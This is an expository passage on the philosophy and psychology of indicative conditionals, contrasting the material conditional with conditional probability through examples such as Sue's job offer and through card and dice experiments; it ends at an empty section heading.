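Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule solves the puzzle without departing from intuition. Judy keeps the probability of Red territory at 1/2 and divides that half in the ratio the officer gave her, so she assigns 3/8 to Red Headquarters and 1/8 to Red Second Company. Minimizing inverse relative information gives the same answer, though Douven and Romeijn do not recommend that measure for every case. They also deny that Judy should conditionalize on e ⊃ h, even if the officer's figure is 1.

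In one of their examples, the listener accepts a conditional as certain. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have sundowners (drinks at sunset) at a hotel. Sarah thinks it may rain but assumes that they could then sit inside. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners." This should not change Sarah's opinion about the weather. But suppose she gave rain a probability of 0.3 and a wedding party a probability of 0.1, and treated the two as independent. Before Marian spoke, the probability of rain and drinks inside was 0.27. Conditionalizing on the material conditional rules out this possibility, and the probability of rain drops from 0.3 to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04.

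Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah learns more than the material conditional. She trusts Marian, so she also learns that something would keep them from sitting inside, and she regards that obstacle as independent of the weather. If she conditionalizes on the obstacle as well, the probability of rain stays at 0.3. This is the right result, but she would get the same probabilities by conditionalizing on the obstacle alone. She already knows that rain and an obstacle together would prevent the drinks, so the existence of an obstacle entails the material conditional e ⊃ h.

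Their reply to another example is less convincing. Harry is surprised to see his friend Sue buying a ski outfit, and he thinks she has probably failed an exam. Then he hears that if she passed, her father will take her on a ski vacation, and he becomes more confident that she passed. Eva and colleagues point out that the outfit and the conditional together can raise the probability that she passed. But the formula for new P(e) applies to whatever probabilities Harry has just before he hears the conditional, including those he formed after seeing the outfit. If he treats it as a material conditional and learns nothing else from it, hearing it cannot make him more confident that she passed. Any increase must have come earlier, when he saw the outfit, but in the story he connects the outfit with passing only after he hears the conditional.

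Eva and colleagues have a stronger argument for the general principle. If someone learns that P(h|e) is 1, she has learned that e without h is impossible, which is the proposition e ⊃ h. The usual Bayesian arguments for conditionalizing then apply to it as to any other proposition. Eva and colleagues also think the fall in P(e) is reasonable, because she has excluded some of the ways e could have been true.

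For messages short of certainty, they recommend inverse relative information, arguing that Judy should choose, from the opinions that fit the message, those she now expects to be most accurate. Suppose her penalty for inaccuracy is minus the logarithm of the probability she gives to the possibility that turns out to be true. If r is her new probability for Red territory, the part of her expected penalty that depends on r is −½ log r − ½ log(1 − r), which is smallest when r is 1/2.

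So in the table, Judy's probability for Red territory jumps from 1/2 if the officer says 0.99, or even 0.9999, to 1/3 if he says 1. Eva and colleagues can answer that only certainty eliminates a possibility, while 0.9999 shifts probability between possibilities. But it is strange that such a small difference in the message matters so much, and the accuracy argument does not explain why. At exactly 1, every opinion that fits the message gives probability zero to an area where Judy now thinks she may be, so every such opinion has an infinite expected penalty, and the value of 1/3 comes from conditionalization alone.

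Eva and colleagues also deny that P(e) should always stay fixed when the conditional is uncertain. They imagine a scientist, Lena, who learns that one of her theories makes an experimental result probable, when she had thought it made the result improbable. If she already expected the result, she should become more confident in the theory, and if she expected the opposite, less confident. Her confidence should stay the same only if she has no opinion about the result. They accommodate this by letting the learner require that P(e) rise, fall or stay the same, depending on whether she thinks the result, h, is more likely than not, less likely than not, or neither. This requirement settles the direction of the change but not its size. Their measure favours keeping P(e) as close as possible to its old value, so it would rank any increase Lena might adopt below a smaller one.

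Other writers defend the fall in P(e). In *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (2010), Bovens studied the version in which the officer is certain and concluded that Judy's probability for Red territory should change, though he later retracted the analysis. According to *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014), an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports the rule that Van Fraassen questioned. In *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020), Vasudevan justifies the fall by assuming that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant.

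Justin Khoo's book *The Meaning of If* (2022) instead proposes a new rule for learning conditionals that permits violations of conditionalization. A reply, *Learning conditionals*, defends conditionalization and attributes a similar effect to the norms that govern assertion and belief. Marian's remark to Sarah shows how such an explanation could work. If Sarah assumes that Marian would speak only with good reason, she can infer that there is an obstacle at the hotel without changing her opinion of the weather.

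## An unlikely job offer, in which e is probably false

Sue has applied for a job. Let e be "Sue gets an offer" and h be "Sue declines it". A friend thinks e is 90% likely to be false, and thinks it only 10% likely that Sue would decline an offer if she got one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on indicative conditionals uses this case to show how much the probability of the material conditional can differ from the conditional probability when e is probably false.

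| Case | Probability | "No offer, or she declines" (e ⊃ h) | "No offer, or she accepts" (e ⊃ not-h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, and she declines | 0.01 | true | false |
| Offer, and she accepts | 0.09 | false | true |
| No offer | 0.90 | true | true |
| **Probability of being true** | | **0.91** | **0.99** |

The probability that she declines, given an offer, is 0.01/0.10, or 0.10. The probability of the material conditional is 0.91, which is 0.81 higher.

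According to the equivalence thesis, the friend should be 91% confident that if Sue gets the offer, she will decline it, and 99% confident that if she gets the offer, she will accept it. On the suppositional view, the two figures are 10% and 90%.

### Opposite conditionals that are both nearly certain

The probabilities of the two material conditionals add up to 1.9. In general,

**P(e ⊃ h) + P(e ⊃ not-h) = 1 + P(not-e).**

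The probabilities of any two propositions add up to the probability that at least one is true plus the probability that both are. At least one of e ⊃ h and e ⊃ not-h is always true, because h makes the first true and not-h makes the second true. Both are true exactly when e is false, because if e is true, the first requires h and the second requires not-h. So P(e ⊃ h) + P(e ⊃ not-h) = 1 + P(not-e). The conditional probabilities P(h|e) and P(not-h|e) always add up to 1, since exactly one of h and not-h holds given e.

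The extra 0.9 in Sue's case is the probability of no offer, which counts towards both material conditionals. On the equivalence thesis, someone can be confident of both without contradicting himself, because together they are equivalent to not-e. He believes that Sue won't get the offer, and has expressed no view about what she would do if she got it.

The equivalence thesis gives an equally odd result when a conditional is denied. In a review of *Suppose and Tell*, Timothy Williamson's 2020 book defending the material conditional, Willer compares "It is not the case that if Mary called heads, she won" with "If Mary called heads, she didn't win". The two sound equivalent, and Williamson agrees that people treat them that way. But a material conditional is false only when its antecedent is true, so on the equivalence thesis the denial entails that Mary called heads. For Sue, "It's not the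 case that if she gets the offer, she'll decline" would have probability 0.09, and "If she gets the offer, she won't decline" would have 0.99. Someone who supposes that the offer comes would give both 0.90.

### The paradoxes of material implication

These results are versions of the two paradoxes of material implication. The conditional e ⊃ h is true whenever e is false or h is true. If the word "if" means the material conditional, then "She didn't touch the wire" entails "If she touched the wire, she got a shock".

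A defender can reply that our intuitions about this inference are unreliable. To test it, we have to imagine being certain that she didn't touch the wire, but people who are certain of that have no use for thoughts that begin "If she touched the wire", and so no practice in assessing them. A simple and generally successful theory may therefore settle the matter.

This reply covers only certainty, but people often use conditionals whose antecedents they merely think improbable. In the encyclopedia entry's example, someone whose partner is about to go away doubts that she will have to contact him. She says that if she does, she'll need a phone number, but she would not say that if she does, she'll manage by telepathy. Yet P(e ⊃ h) can never be lower than P(not-e), so if she is 90% sure that she won't have to contact him, she should be at least 90% sure of the material conditional about telepathy.

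The paradox of the true consequent also arises when the consequent is not certain. Someone who is certain of h and thinks e possible assigns h probability 1 given e, so she should accept "if e, h" on either view. Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, considers a voter who is only 90% sure that the Conservatives will win an election, and who rejects the claim that they will win if a terrible scandal engulfs the Prime Minister and most of the Cabinet. Suppose he gives the scandal a probability of 2%, and the party a 5% chance of winning if it breaks. The material conditional is false only if the scandal breaks and the party loses, so its probability is 1 − 0.02 × 0.95, or 0.981.

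The truth table also causes trouble when conditionals are parts of longer sentences. It makes "If the Conservatives lose, Thatcher will resign, or if they win, she will" a logical truth, since one of the two antecedents must be false. Anyone who rejects the first half then has to accept the second. Edgington also reports a "proof" of the existence of God, due to W. D. Hart. If there is no God, then "If I pray, God will answer my prayers" is false. But I do not pray, so the truth table makes that conditional true, and it follows that God exists.

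### Could we still tell good conditionals from bad ones?

Gottlob Frege, who built the truth-functional conditional into modern logic, wanted a language for mathematics and did not much mind if it departed from ordinary "if". Edgington's encyclopedia entry argues against replacing "if" with ⊃ in all serious reasoning. It says people who reasoned with ⊃ would be "intellectually disabled", because they could not tell believable conditionals from unbelievable ones when the antecedent was probably false.

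The charge is largely right, with one qualification. The table gives some conditionals about Sue. The figure for a week's delay is invented for comparison.

| If Sue gets the offer, … | P(h\|e) | P(e ⊃ h) |
|---|---|---|
| she will accept it | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| she will ask for a week to think | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| she will decline it | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| she will reply by telepathy | 0 | 0.90 |

As the conditional probability goes from 0 to 1, the probability of the material conditional goes only from 0.90 to 1, but the order stays the same. So someone who used only ⊃ could still tell that Sue is more likely to accept than to decline. But they could not use a general rule such as "believe whatever is over 80% probable", because every conditional about what Sue would do if offered the job would pass.

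She would also make mistakes when comparing conditionals with different antecedents. The conditional probability is 0.67 for "if it's even, it's not a six", said of a fair die roll, and 0.10 for "if Sue gets the offer, she'll decline". The material conditionals have probabilities of 0.83 and 0.91, which reverses the order. She could correct for this by subtracting P(not-e) from P(e ⊃ h) and dividing by P(e), but the result is P(h|e).

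### Grice: true, but misleading to say

Grice defended the equivalence thesis by distinguishing what is true from what is proper to say. Suppose someone is sure that John is in the pub and knows that he never goes near libraries. If they say "He is either in the pub or in the library", that is true but misleading, because a listener will assume that they don't know which. On Grice's view, "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library" is true and misleading for the same reason. Likewise, Sue's friend should not say "If she gets the offer, she'll decline", because he could say "She won't get the offer", which is more informative and almost as probable (0.90 compared with 0.91).

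Edgington replies that the problem arises with what people believe, before they say anything. She imagines an opinion poll that asks only whether the respondent thinks each statement is true. One voter answers yes to "The Labour Party won't win" and no to "If the Labour Party wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service". On the equivalence thesis, he is as inconsistent as someone who says that a thing is red and square but denies that it is red. Nobody would call him inconsistent, and he isn't trying to make helpful conversation, so a concern to avoid misleading people cannot explain his answers.

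The poll supports Grice's account of "or". A respondent who is sure that John is in the pub should answer yes to "He is in the pub or in the library", even if it would be pointless to volunteer this. But if Sue's friend took the poll, he would answer no to "If she gets the offer, she'll decline".

Jackson (1979), in *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals*, accepts the equivalence thesis but raises further objections to Grice's defence of it. He takes the defence to rest on the rule that we should assert the stronger of two statements when their probabilities are close. But it is perfectly good to say "If the sun goes out of existence in ten minutes, the earth will be plunged into darkness in about eighteen", although "The sun won't go out of existence in ten minutes" is stronger and practically as probable.

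The rule also cannot distinguish between statements of equal strength. "The sun will rise tomorrow, but if it doesn't, the world will end" sounds fine, while "The sun will rise tomorrow, but if it doesn't, it won't matter" sounds absurd. On the equivalence thesis, both are equivalent to "The sun will rise tomorrow", because its truth alone makes either conditional true.

If Grice were right, "or" and "if" should seem equally problematic. But people readily accept that "p or q" follows from p, and not that "if not-p, q" does.

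### Jackson: true, and proper to say only if robust

Jackson's own defence is that "if" signals robustness, meaning, as in the coin example, that e ⊃ h stays probable given e. If the friend learns that Sue has the offer, the probability of "no offer, or she declines" falls from 0.91 to 0.10, while that of "no offer, or she accepts" falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. So the friend may say that she'll accept the offer if she gets it, but not that she'll decline it if she gets it.

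Jackson has independent reasons for thinking that robustness matters. Suppose he reads in the paper that Hyperion won the 4.15. It would be wrong of him to tell George that "either Hyperion or Hydrogen won". But suppose the winner's name is too blurred to read beyond the H, and the only other runner with that initial is Hydrogen, who had almost no chance. Then the same remark is fine, although it is still only slightly more probable than "Hyperion won". If he now learned that Hyperion had lost, he would conclude that Hydrogen won, whereas in the first case he would withdraw the remark.

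The signal is useful because listeners then know that they can infer h if they learn e. Jackson compares "if" with "but". "He is poor but happy" has the same truth conditions as "He is poor and happy", and "but" only adds a signal of contrast.

Jackson's account gives the right verdicts on what people say, but it gets them entirely from conditional probability. It requires that P(e ⊃ h) and P(e ⊃ h | e) both be high. P(e ⊃ h | e) equals P(h|e), and P(e ⊃ h) is never lower than P(h|e). So any conditional that meets the second requirement, robustness, also meets the first.

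Jackson sees this as a success. Adams had argued that people assert "if e, h" to the extent that P(h|e) is high, and Jackson wants to explain why. He objects that simply declaring that "if" has the truth conditions of ⊃ and that people assert it according to P(h|e) would not do this, because "conjoining is not explaining". Robustness is supposed to connect the two.

The explanation works only if people believe conditionals to the degree that they believe the material conditional, and use P(h|e) only when deciding what to say. Edgington answers that there is no evidence of this. The encyclopedia entry contrasts conditionals with the remark "Even Gödel understood truth-functional logic", which people would call true but oddly put, because Gödel was a great logician. But they think a conditional such as "If Sue gets the offer, she'll decline" is probably wrong.

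Jackson foresaw the difficulty. People normally dissent from what a speaker literally says, so someone who sees no contrast between poverty and happiness doesn't call "He is poor but happy" false for that reason. But Jackson thinks there are exceptions. Suppose someone says that the next club president will come from Tom, Dick and Harry, and a listener thinks Tom will probably win but George has the next best chance. The listener thinks the statement is probably true, but may well object because the speaker has signalled that George is out of the running. According to Jackson, this happens when the signal, if correct, would guarantee that the statement is probable. Conditionals meet this condition, because a high P(h|e) guarantees a high P(e ⊃ h).

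That may explain why Sue's friend answers no. But it also means that his answer doesn't show whether he thinks the conditional is false, so ordinary agreement and disagreement can no longer be evidence for the truth table. Jackson keeps the equivalence thesis as a claim about truth but concedes that P(h|e) governs how people use "if". That amounts to conceding that P(h|e) measures confidence in "if e, h".

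### Williamson: a useful rule of thumb that misleads

Williamson concedes more than Jackson, because he accepts that the suppositional view describes how people believe conditionals as well as how they assert them. In *Suppose and Tell* he describes a "Suppositional Procedure", in which one supposes e, works out what follows by whatever means are available, and takes the same attitude to "if e, h" as one has reached towards h. But he regards this as a heuristic that is usually reliable and sometimes wrong. On his view, the friend's 10% is a mistake, and the correct figure is 91%.

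In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) gives the example of sniffing food to check whether it is still good to eat. This is quick and easy, but food can go bad without smelling bad. He argues that many apparent counterexamples in philosophy come from heuristics, which can lead people to judgements that contradict one another. When they do, no theory can fit all the judgements, so even a true theory will seem to have counterexamples. In *Suppose and Tell*, he argues that the Suppositional Procedure is inconsistent in this way, and that no meaning of "if" could make it always right.

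He still has to show that "if" means the material conditional in particular. One reason to think it does is that e ⊃ h is the strongest proposition whose probability is never lower than P(h|e). To see this, let X be any proposition with that property, and suppose that e is possible but e without h is not. Then P(h|e) is 1, so X must be certain too. The remaining cases are exactly those in which e ⊃ h is true. X is certain however the probability is spread over them, so it must be true in all of them, which means that e ⊃ h entails X. If "if e, h" means e ⊃ h, people who follow the procedure will never be more confident of a conditional than they should be.

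His other reason is that people also accept conditionals on testimony. He imagines a nuclear power plant with several warning lights connected to one detector. If the detector is working, all the lights are red when the core is overheating and green when it is not. If the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees only the east light, which is red, and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another sees only the west light, which is green, and reports that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. A controller who trusts both concludes that the detector is broken. She is right, and her conclusion follows if the reports are material conditionals, since e ⊃ h and e ⊃ not-h together are equivalent to not-e.

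In *Williamson's Abductive Case for the Material Conditional Account*, van Rooij, Krzyżanowska and Douven (2023) show that the controller could reach her conclusion without the truth table. The red light rules out "working and not overheating", and the green light rules out "working and overheating". Only a broken detector fits both observations, and she can infer this from the fact that each engineer had grounds for his report.

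The case also differs from Sue's because, for each engineer, e without h (or e without not-h) is impossible, so the conditional probability and the probability of the material conditional are both 1. Like the example of the two balls in the bag, it therefore doesn't favour either measure. Jackson had described a similar pair of speakers. Harry says that if Fred went to the concert, he went by car, because of a transport strike. George says that if Fred went, he didn't go by car, because he refuses on principle to use one. They conclude that Fred didn't go. Jackson's explanation is that P(h|e) and P(not-h|e) can both be high if they are relative to different evidence.

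Willer describes another of Williamson's examples, in which the two measures do conflict. An expert psychiatrist says in a lecture that a certain area of the brain is enlarged in congenital liars. Her listeners accept that if she is a congenital liar, that area of her brain is enlarged. But if they suppose that she is a congenital liar, they have little reason to trust what she said, so P(h|e) should be low. This is better evidence for Williamson than the power plant example. A supporter of the suppositional view can answer that listeners accept the conditional because they treat the psychiatrist's claim as established. If they seriously wondered whether she had made it up, they would probably stop believing the conditional.

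Van Rooij and colleagues also doubt that people take conditional testimony as Williamson supposes. They cite experiments by Collins and colleagues in which participants heard an expert or a novice assert a conditional, such as that if a patient on the ward has malaria, they will make a good recovery. This raised participants' ratings of P(h|e), especially when the speaker was an expert. Their ratings of e and of h stayed the same unless they had thought both very unlikely beforehand, in which case both went up. But someone who conditionalizes only on e ⊃ h should lower her probability for e and raise her probability for h. *Williamson on conditionals and testimony* similarly argues that cases of conflicting conditionals support neither the material conditional nor Williamson's claim that the Suppositional Procedure gives way to testimony.

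Williamson's diagnosis of inconsistency is also disputed. *Suppositional Attitudes and the Reliability of Heuristics for Assessing Conditionals* (2022) argues that the contradictions probably come from his assumptions about what it is to reject something under a supposition, and that another natural understanding of rejection blocks them. *Non-propositionalism and the Suppositional Rule* defends theories like Adams's, on which conditionals do not express propositions, against the same arguments.

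A further objection is that the procedure would be a very poor heuristic if the equivalence thesis were true. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of a friend, Alice, and the claim that if she gets lost in Death Valley in July, the heat won't kill her. The chance that any given person will die of heat or cold is below 1 in 10,000, so the material conditional is more than 99.99% probable. Yet people who suppose that Alice is lost there give the conditional a probability near zero. Williamson says that the procedure's errors are cautious ones, since it never makes people too confident of a conditional. But one would not expect a reliable heuristic to be wrong by nearly 100 percentage points, especially when similar cases are easy to construct. Van Rooij and colleagues call this a bias, and an odd one, because people need it to avoid disasters.

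They also express the gap in money. Suppose the friend sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the conditional "if Sue gets the offer, she'll decline" is true. If the equivalence thesis is correct, the ticket pays out with probability 0.91, so he should expect to lose 81 cents, which equals the gap. Whether he loses depends on what happens if no offer comes. If the buyer gets a refund, 10 cents is the fair price. Williamson has to say that the buyer has won, which the seller would be unlikely to accept.

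A laboratory can establish that food is bad, whatever it smells like, but the friend's procedure has no comparable test. Suppose there were a thousand applicants like Sue. About a hundred would get an offer, and about ten of those would decline, which matches the 10% that the friend arrived at by supposing. "No offer, or she declines" would be true of about 910 of the thousand. Both figures are accurate, so no count of applicants could show that the friend had made a mistake. To show that he had, Williamson has to rely on his theoretical arguments about what "if" means.

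### Gheorghiu: "h whenever e"

Gheorghiu's 2026 defence covers only lawlike conditionals, such as the one about the barometer and the storm. He blames the paradoxes on a confusion between truth in a theory and truth in a model, and does not claim that ordinary speakers misjudge cases like Sue's. A conditional is true in a theory if it follows from the theory's assumptions, and true in a model if it holds in one particular situation. On a day when the needle is steady, the barometer conditional is true in the model because its antecedent is false, but someone who asserts it means that it follows from meteorology.

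He treats "If unicorns exist, then 2 + 2 = 4" in the same way. The truth table makes it true because its antecedent is false and its consequent is true, either of which is enough. He thinks it sounds absurd because its two parts have nothing to do with each other, and because people end up reading it as a claim about what would happen if there were unicorns. It is harmless when read as "2 + 2 = 4 whenever unicorns exist", since 2 + 2 is always 4. He holds that one cannot call the sentence either true or false when no background theory connects the two parts.

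This removes the paradoxes, but not through the truth table alone, because the claim that e ⊃ h holds in every situation a theory allows is stronger than e ⊃ h. It resembles strict implication, which *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) defines as the truth of the material conditional in every "accessible" world. The paper also argues that the material conditional is the wrong analysis of claims about what happens if one intervenes on a variable, because it would make them true whenever nobody intervenes. Gheorghiu could agree, since he sets causal claims aside and wants ⊃ to record only co-variation, meaning that h is true whenever e is.

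No theory settles what Sue will do with an offer, so Gheorghiu is not committed to saying that both conditionals about her are almost certainly true. But his proposal also cannot account for the friend's opinion that she would probably accept, because a claim either follows from a theory or does not, while the friend's confidence comes in degrees. Gheorghiu mentions Edgington's charge, but his proposal does not answer it for conditionals that are merely probable.

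The probability of e ⊃ h also doesn't measure co-variation. Suppose a broken barometer's needle falls at random on one day in ten, in a place where there is a storm on one day in ten. The probability of a storm is 0.10 whether or not the needle falls, so the two do not vary together. Yet the probability of e ⊃ h, that the needle doesn't fall or there is a storm, is 0.91.

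## Card experiments on the probability people give to "if"

Psychologists have used packs of cards to find out what probability people give to "if e, h". The experimenter tells a participant how many cards in a pack are yellow with a circle, yellow without one, and so on, then asks how probable "if the card is yellow, it has a circle" is for a card drawn at random. The numbers of each kind of card determine both P(e ⊃ h) and P(h|e), so the experimenter can see which one the answer matches.

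She also compares the answer with P(e and h), the probability that e and h are both true. The theory of mental models, long influential in psychology, predicts that some people will give this number, because someone who hears "if e, h" first pictures only the case in which both are true and needs more effort to work out the other cases that fit the conditional. Until Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues revised the theory in 2015, the cases that fit were all those in which e ⊃ h is true, so people who thought it through should have arrived at the material conditional.

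### Packs that separate the three quantities

The three probabilities diverge when few of the cards fit e. If fewer cards fit e but the same share of them fit h, P(e ⊃ h) rises towards 1 and P(h|e) stays the same, as with the loaded die. P(e and h) falls towards 0.

Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of "If"*, described four imaginary packs of 2,000 cards. Each card had an A or a B on it, in red or blue. Here e is "the card has an A" and h is "the card is red".

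| Pack | Red A | Blue A | Red B | Blue B | P(e ⊃ h) | P(h\|e) | P(e and h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 950 | 950 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Of the 2,000 cards in Pack 4, only the 100 blue As make "not an A, or red" false, so P(e ⊃ h) is 1 − 100/2,000, or 0.95. Of the 200 As, 100 are red, so P(h|e) is 0.50, and P(e and h) is 100/2,000, or 0.05.

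Packs 1 and 4 each have 100 blue As, so someone who judges by the material conditional should give the same answer for both, even though 90% of the As are red in Pack 1 and only half are red in Pack 4. Someone who judges by P(h|e) should give the same answer for Packs 1 and 3, and someone who judges by P(e and h) should give the same answer for Packs 1 and 2.

### What people answered

*Conditionals and conditional probability* (Evans, Handley and Over, 2003) reports three experiments of this kind. Half of the participants gave the conditional probability, and most of the others gave the probability of "e and h". Evans and his colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis that people use the probability of the material conditional.

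Oberauer and Wilhelm found a similar pattern with 61 high-school students, who each judged all four packs, and in an internet survey of 2,255 people, who each judged one. The share of red cards among the As made the most difference. Ratings of the conditional were high for Packs 1 and 3 and low for Packs 2 and 4. In the survey, 52% of people gave the conditional exactly the same probability as they gave to an A being red, and another 10% gave it exactly the same probability as drawing a red A. Hardly anyone seemed to use the material conditional. Ratings were also slightly higher for packs with more red As, as they would be if a minority used P(e and h). If people had used the material conditional, ratings would have been lower for those packs, because they also had more blue As.

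Participants in these two experiments had to imagine that someone had drawn ten cards, and say how likely "If a card has an A, then it is red" was to be true of the ten. Taken strictly, the statement is true if none of the ten is a blue A, which has a probability of about 0.60 for Packs 1 and 4, 0.95 for Pack 3 and less than 0.01 for Pack 2. The ratings do not fit these figures either, since Pack 3 should then have scored far above Pack 1. But 90% is not the right answer for Pack 1 on the strict reading, so many participants may have replaced the question about ten cards with an easier one about one card. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem. As Wang and colleagues (2022) point out, their experiments used only singular conditionals, which concern one particular draw.

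In a third experiment, Oberauer and Wilhelm did not mention probability. They told 2,198 people that someone claims, as a general rule about the pack, "If there is an A on a card, then it is red", and asked whether this was true or false. For Packs 1 to 4, 21%, 10%, 20% and 12% said "true". Oberauer and Wilhelm suggest that people accept a conditional once P(h|e) passes a threshold close to 1, which varies from person to person. These results are weaker evidence against the material conditional than the ratings are. Every pack contains blue As, so the material conditional reading, "every card either is not an A or is red", is false of all four, and about 80% to 90% of people said the rule was false. Only the variation between packs in the share who said "true" favours P(h|e).

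Later studies also found two main groups of participants. In *Thinking about conditionals* (2007), Evans, Handley and colleagues gave 120 people three tasks with abstract conditionals. According to Skovgaard Olsen's review, *Putting Inferentialism and the Suppositional Theory of Conditionals to the Test* (2017), 58% answered with the conditional probability and 38% with the probability of "e and h". Those who used the conditional probability generally scored higher on cognitive ability. In another 2007 study, by Oberauer and colleagues, 70% answered with the conditional probability and 18% with the probability of "e and h".

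Some people's tendency to answer with P(e and h) in the card experiments seems to come partly from the artificial material. *The probability of causal conditionals* (Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2007) used everyday conditionals about causes instead of cards. P(h|e) was by far the best predictor of people's judgements, and they showed no tendency to answer with P(e and h).

### Practice and the conjunction answer

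In 2011, Fugard and colleagues replaced the cards with pictures of six-sided dice. Each side had a coloured shape on it, and participants judged how sure they could be of a conditional such as "If the side shows a square, then the side shows red". Across two experiments, 131 participants each judged 71 dice. Pfeifer, one of the researchers, reports in *The new psychology of reasoning* (2013) that the share of answers matching the conditional probability rose from around 40% at the start to nearly 80% at the end. Most of those who switched to it had begun by giving the probability of "e and h".

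Pfeifer then repeated the task with some sides covered. Suppose a die has one black circle, one black shape that is not a circle, two white shapes and two covered sides. The conditional is "if the side facing up shows black, then the side shows a circle". If both covered sides have black circles, three of the four black sides have circles, and if both have black shapes that are not circles, only one of the four does. So P(h|e) lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The probability of the material conditional lies between 3/6 and 5/6, and that of "black and a circle" between 1/6 and 3/6. Participants gave a lower and an upper bound for each die.

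Twenty Cambridge students, none of whom studied mathematics, philosophy, computer science or psychology, gave 340 answers. Of these, 65.6% matched the conditional probability, 5.6% matched "e and h", and one (0.3%) matched the material conditional. The share matching the conditional probability rose from 38.3% over the first three dice to 83.3% over the last three. Some participants ignored the covered sides when they worked out the lower bound, which gives 1/2 instead of 1/4 for the die above.

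Pfeifer offers several explanations for the conjunction answers. People may count the "e and h" cases but forget to divide by the number of e-cases. They may repeat the first number they read, since experimenters usually list the "e and h" cases first. Or the wording may mislead them. If an experimenter asks how likely the conditional is to be *true*, a participant who thinks it is neither true nor false when e is false may count only the cases in which e and h both hold. Pfeifer therefore recommends asking whether the conditional "holds". The first explanation best fits the shift away from conjunction answers with practice, because someone who has forgotten a step may remember it after judging a few dozen dice.

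### When the card is known not to fit e

If e is known to be false, P(e ⊃ h) is 1, whatever the pack contains. Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Evidence for the Jeffrey Table*, tested this case with 80 students at Shaanxi Normal University in China. One of their packs contained 90 round red cards, 10 round blue ones, 50 square red ones and 50 square blue ones. They told half the students that a square red card had been drawn, and the other half that a square blue card had. Then they asked how credible it was, for that card, "that if the card is round then it is red". In a second pack, 60 of the 100 round cards were red.

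| Card drawn | 90% of round cards are red | 60% of round cards are red |
|---|---|---|
| Square and red | 63% | 43% |
| Square and blue | 44% | 29% |

The figures are average ratings. Nobody gave 100%, the only answer that fits the material conditional. The ratings rose with the share of round cards that were red, but stayed well below that share because a minority gave very low numbers. P(h|e) also cannot explain why ratings were higher when the square card was red.

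A defender of the equivalence thesis could object that someone who has just learned that a card is square can hardly treat its being round as an open possibility. She may take the question to be about what colour the card *would* have been if it had been round, but the equivalence thesis concerns only indicative conditionals. This objection does not apply to the experiments in which the card is still unknown.

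### When e has no bearing on h

In the earlier experiments with everyday material, the antecedent e usually made the consequent h more probable. Crupi and Iacona discuss an example by the philosopher Igor Douven that shows why this matters. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin a million times. "If there's a head in the first ten tosses, there will be a head in the first million" sounds right. "If Barcelona wins the Champions League, there will be a head in the first million tosses" sounds absurd, although the probability of h given e and the probability of the material conditional are practically 1 in both cases.

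Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer (2016), in *The relevance effect and conditionals*, tested whether the match between "if e, h" and P(h|e) survives in such cases. They measured relevance by P(h|e) − P(h|not-e). This always has the same sign as the increase in probability, because

P(h|e) − P(h) = P(not-e) × [P(h|e) − P(h|not-e)].

So e is positively relevant when it supports h, negatively relevant when it countersupports h, and irrelevant when it does neither.

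Participants read short stories. In one, Sophia is looking for a Christmas present for her 13-year-old son Tim, who loves live role-playing. The consequent h is "Tim will be excited about his present". The antecedent e is about an orc costume, which supports h, a Barbie doll, which counts against it, or Sophia's habit of wearing shoes, which is irrelevant. Participants judged the probability of h on the supposition that e, and then rated a sentence combining the two. Of the 348 people in the final sample, 94 rated how probable "if e, h" was and 89 rated how acceptable it was. The others rated sentences of the form "even if e, still h".

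| Relation of e to h | Rise in rating of "if e, h" per point of P(h\|e) | Average rating when P(h\|e) is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| e supports h | 0.78 | 97% |
| e countersupports h | 0.60 | 63% |
| e is irrelevant to h | 0.42 | 46% |

When the antecedent e supported the consequent h, participants' ratings of "if e, h" were close to P(h|e). When e was irrelevant to h, the ratings as a whole no longer matched P(h|e). Some participants still rated the conditional at P(h|e), while others ignored P(h|e) altogether. Ratings of "even if e, still h" matched P(h|e) whether or not e was relevant. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues suggest that people who hear "if e, h" assume by default that e supports h, go straight to evaluating P(h|e), and lower their rating of the conditional when the assumption turns out to be false. This would explain why earlier researchers found such a good match, since most of those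 who used realistic examples chose ones in which e supports h.

The result counts against the suppositional view as a complete description of how people judge conditionals, but it does not support the material conditional either. When P(h|e) is 100%, P(e ⊃ h) is also 100%, so an average rating of 46% is equally far from both. When P(h|e) is lower, P(e ⊃ h) is at least as high as P(h|e), so rating the conditional below P(h|e) moves people further from P(e ⊃ h). Some theorists conclude that part of the meaning of "if" is that e supports h.

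Experiments with cards had not shown an effect of relevance. A 2007 study by Oberauer and colleagues included packs in which e was irrelevant to h and found no effect. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues reply that people have no expectations about how letters and colours go together in an imaginary pack, so the pack cannot violate any. If they are right, card experiments are good at separating P(h|e) from P(e ⊃ h) but poor at detecting anything else that people want from a conditional.

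*If Probable, Then Acceptable* (2025) put the same questions to language models, prompting them to judge how probable or acceptable a conditional was. Their answers correlated only weakly with the probability they assign to the sentence as a string of words. Long sentences are improbable strings whatever they mean, so the paper also used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, adjusted for the text's length. That correlation was weak to moderate. The probability of the string is therefore a poor substitute for a model's stated rating of "if e, h" when comparing models with people.

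### What the answers can and cannot settle

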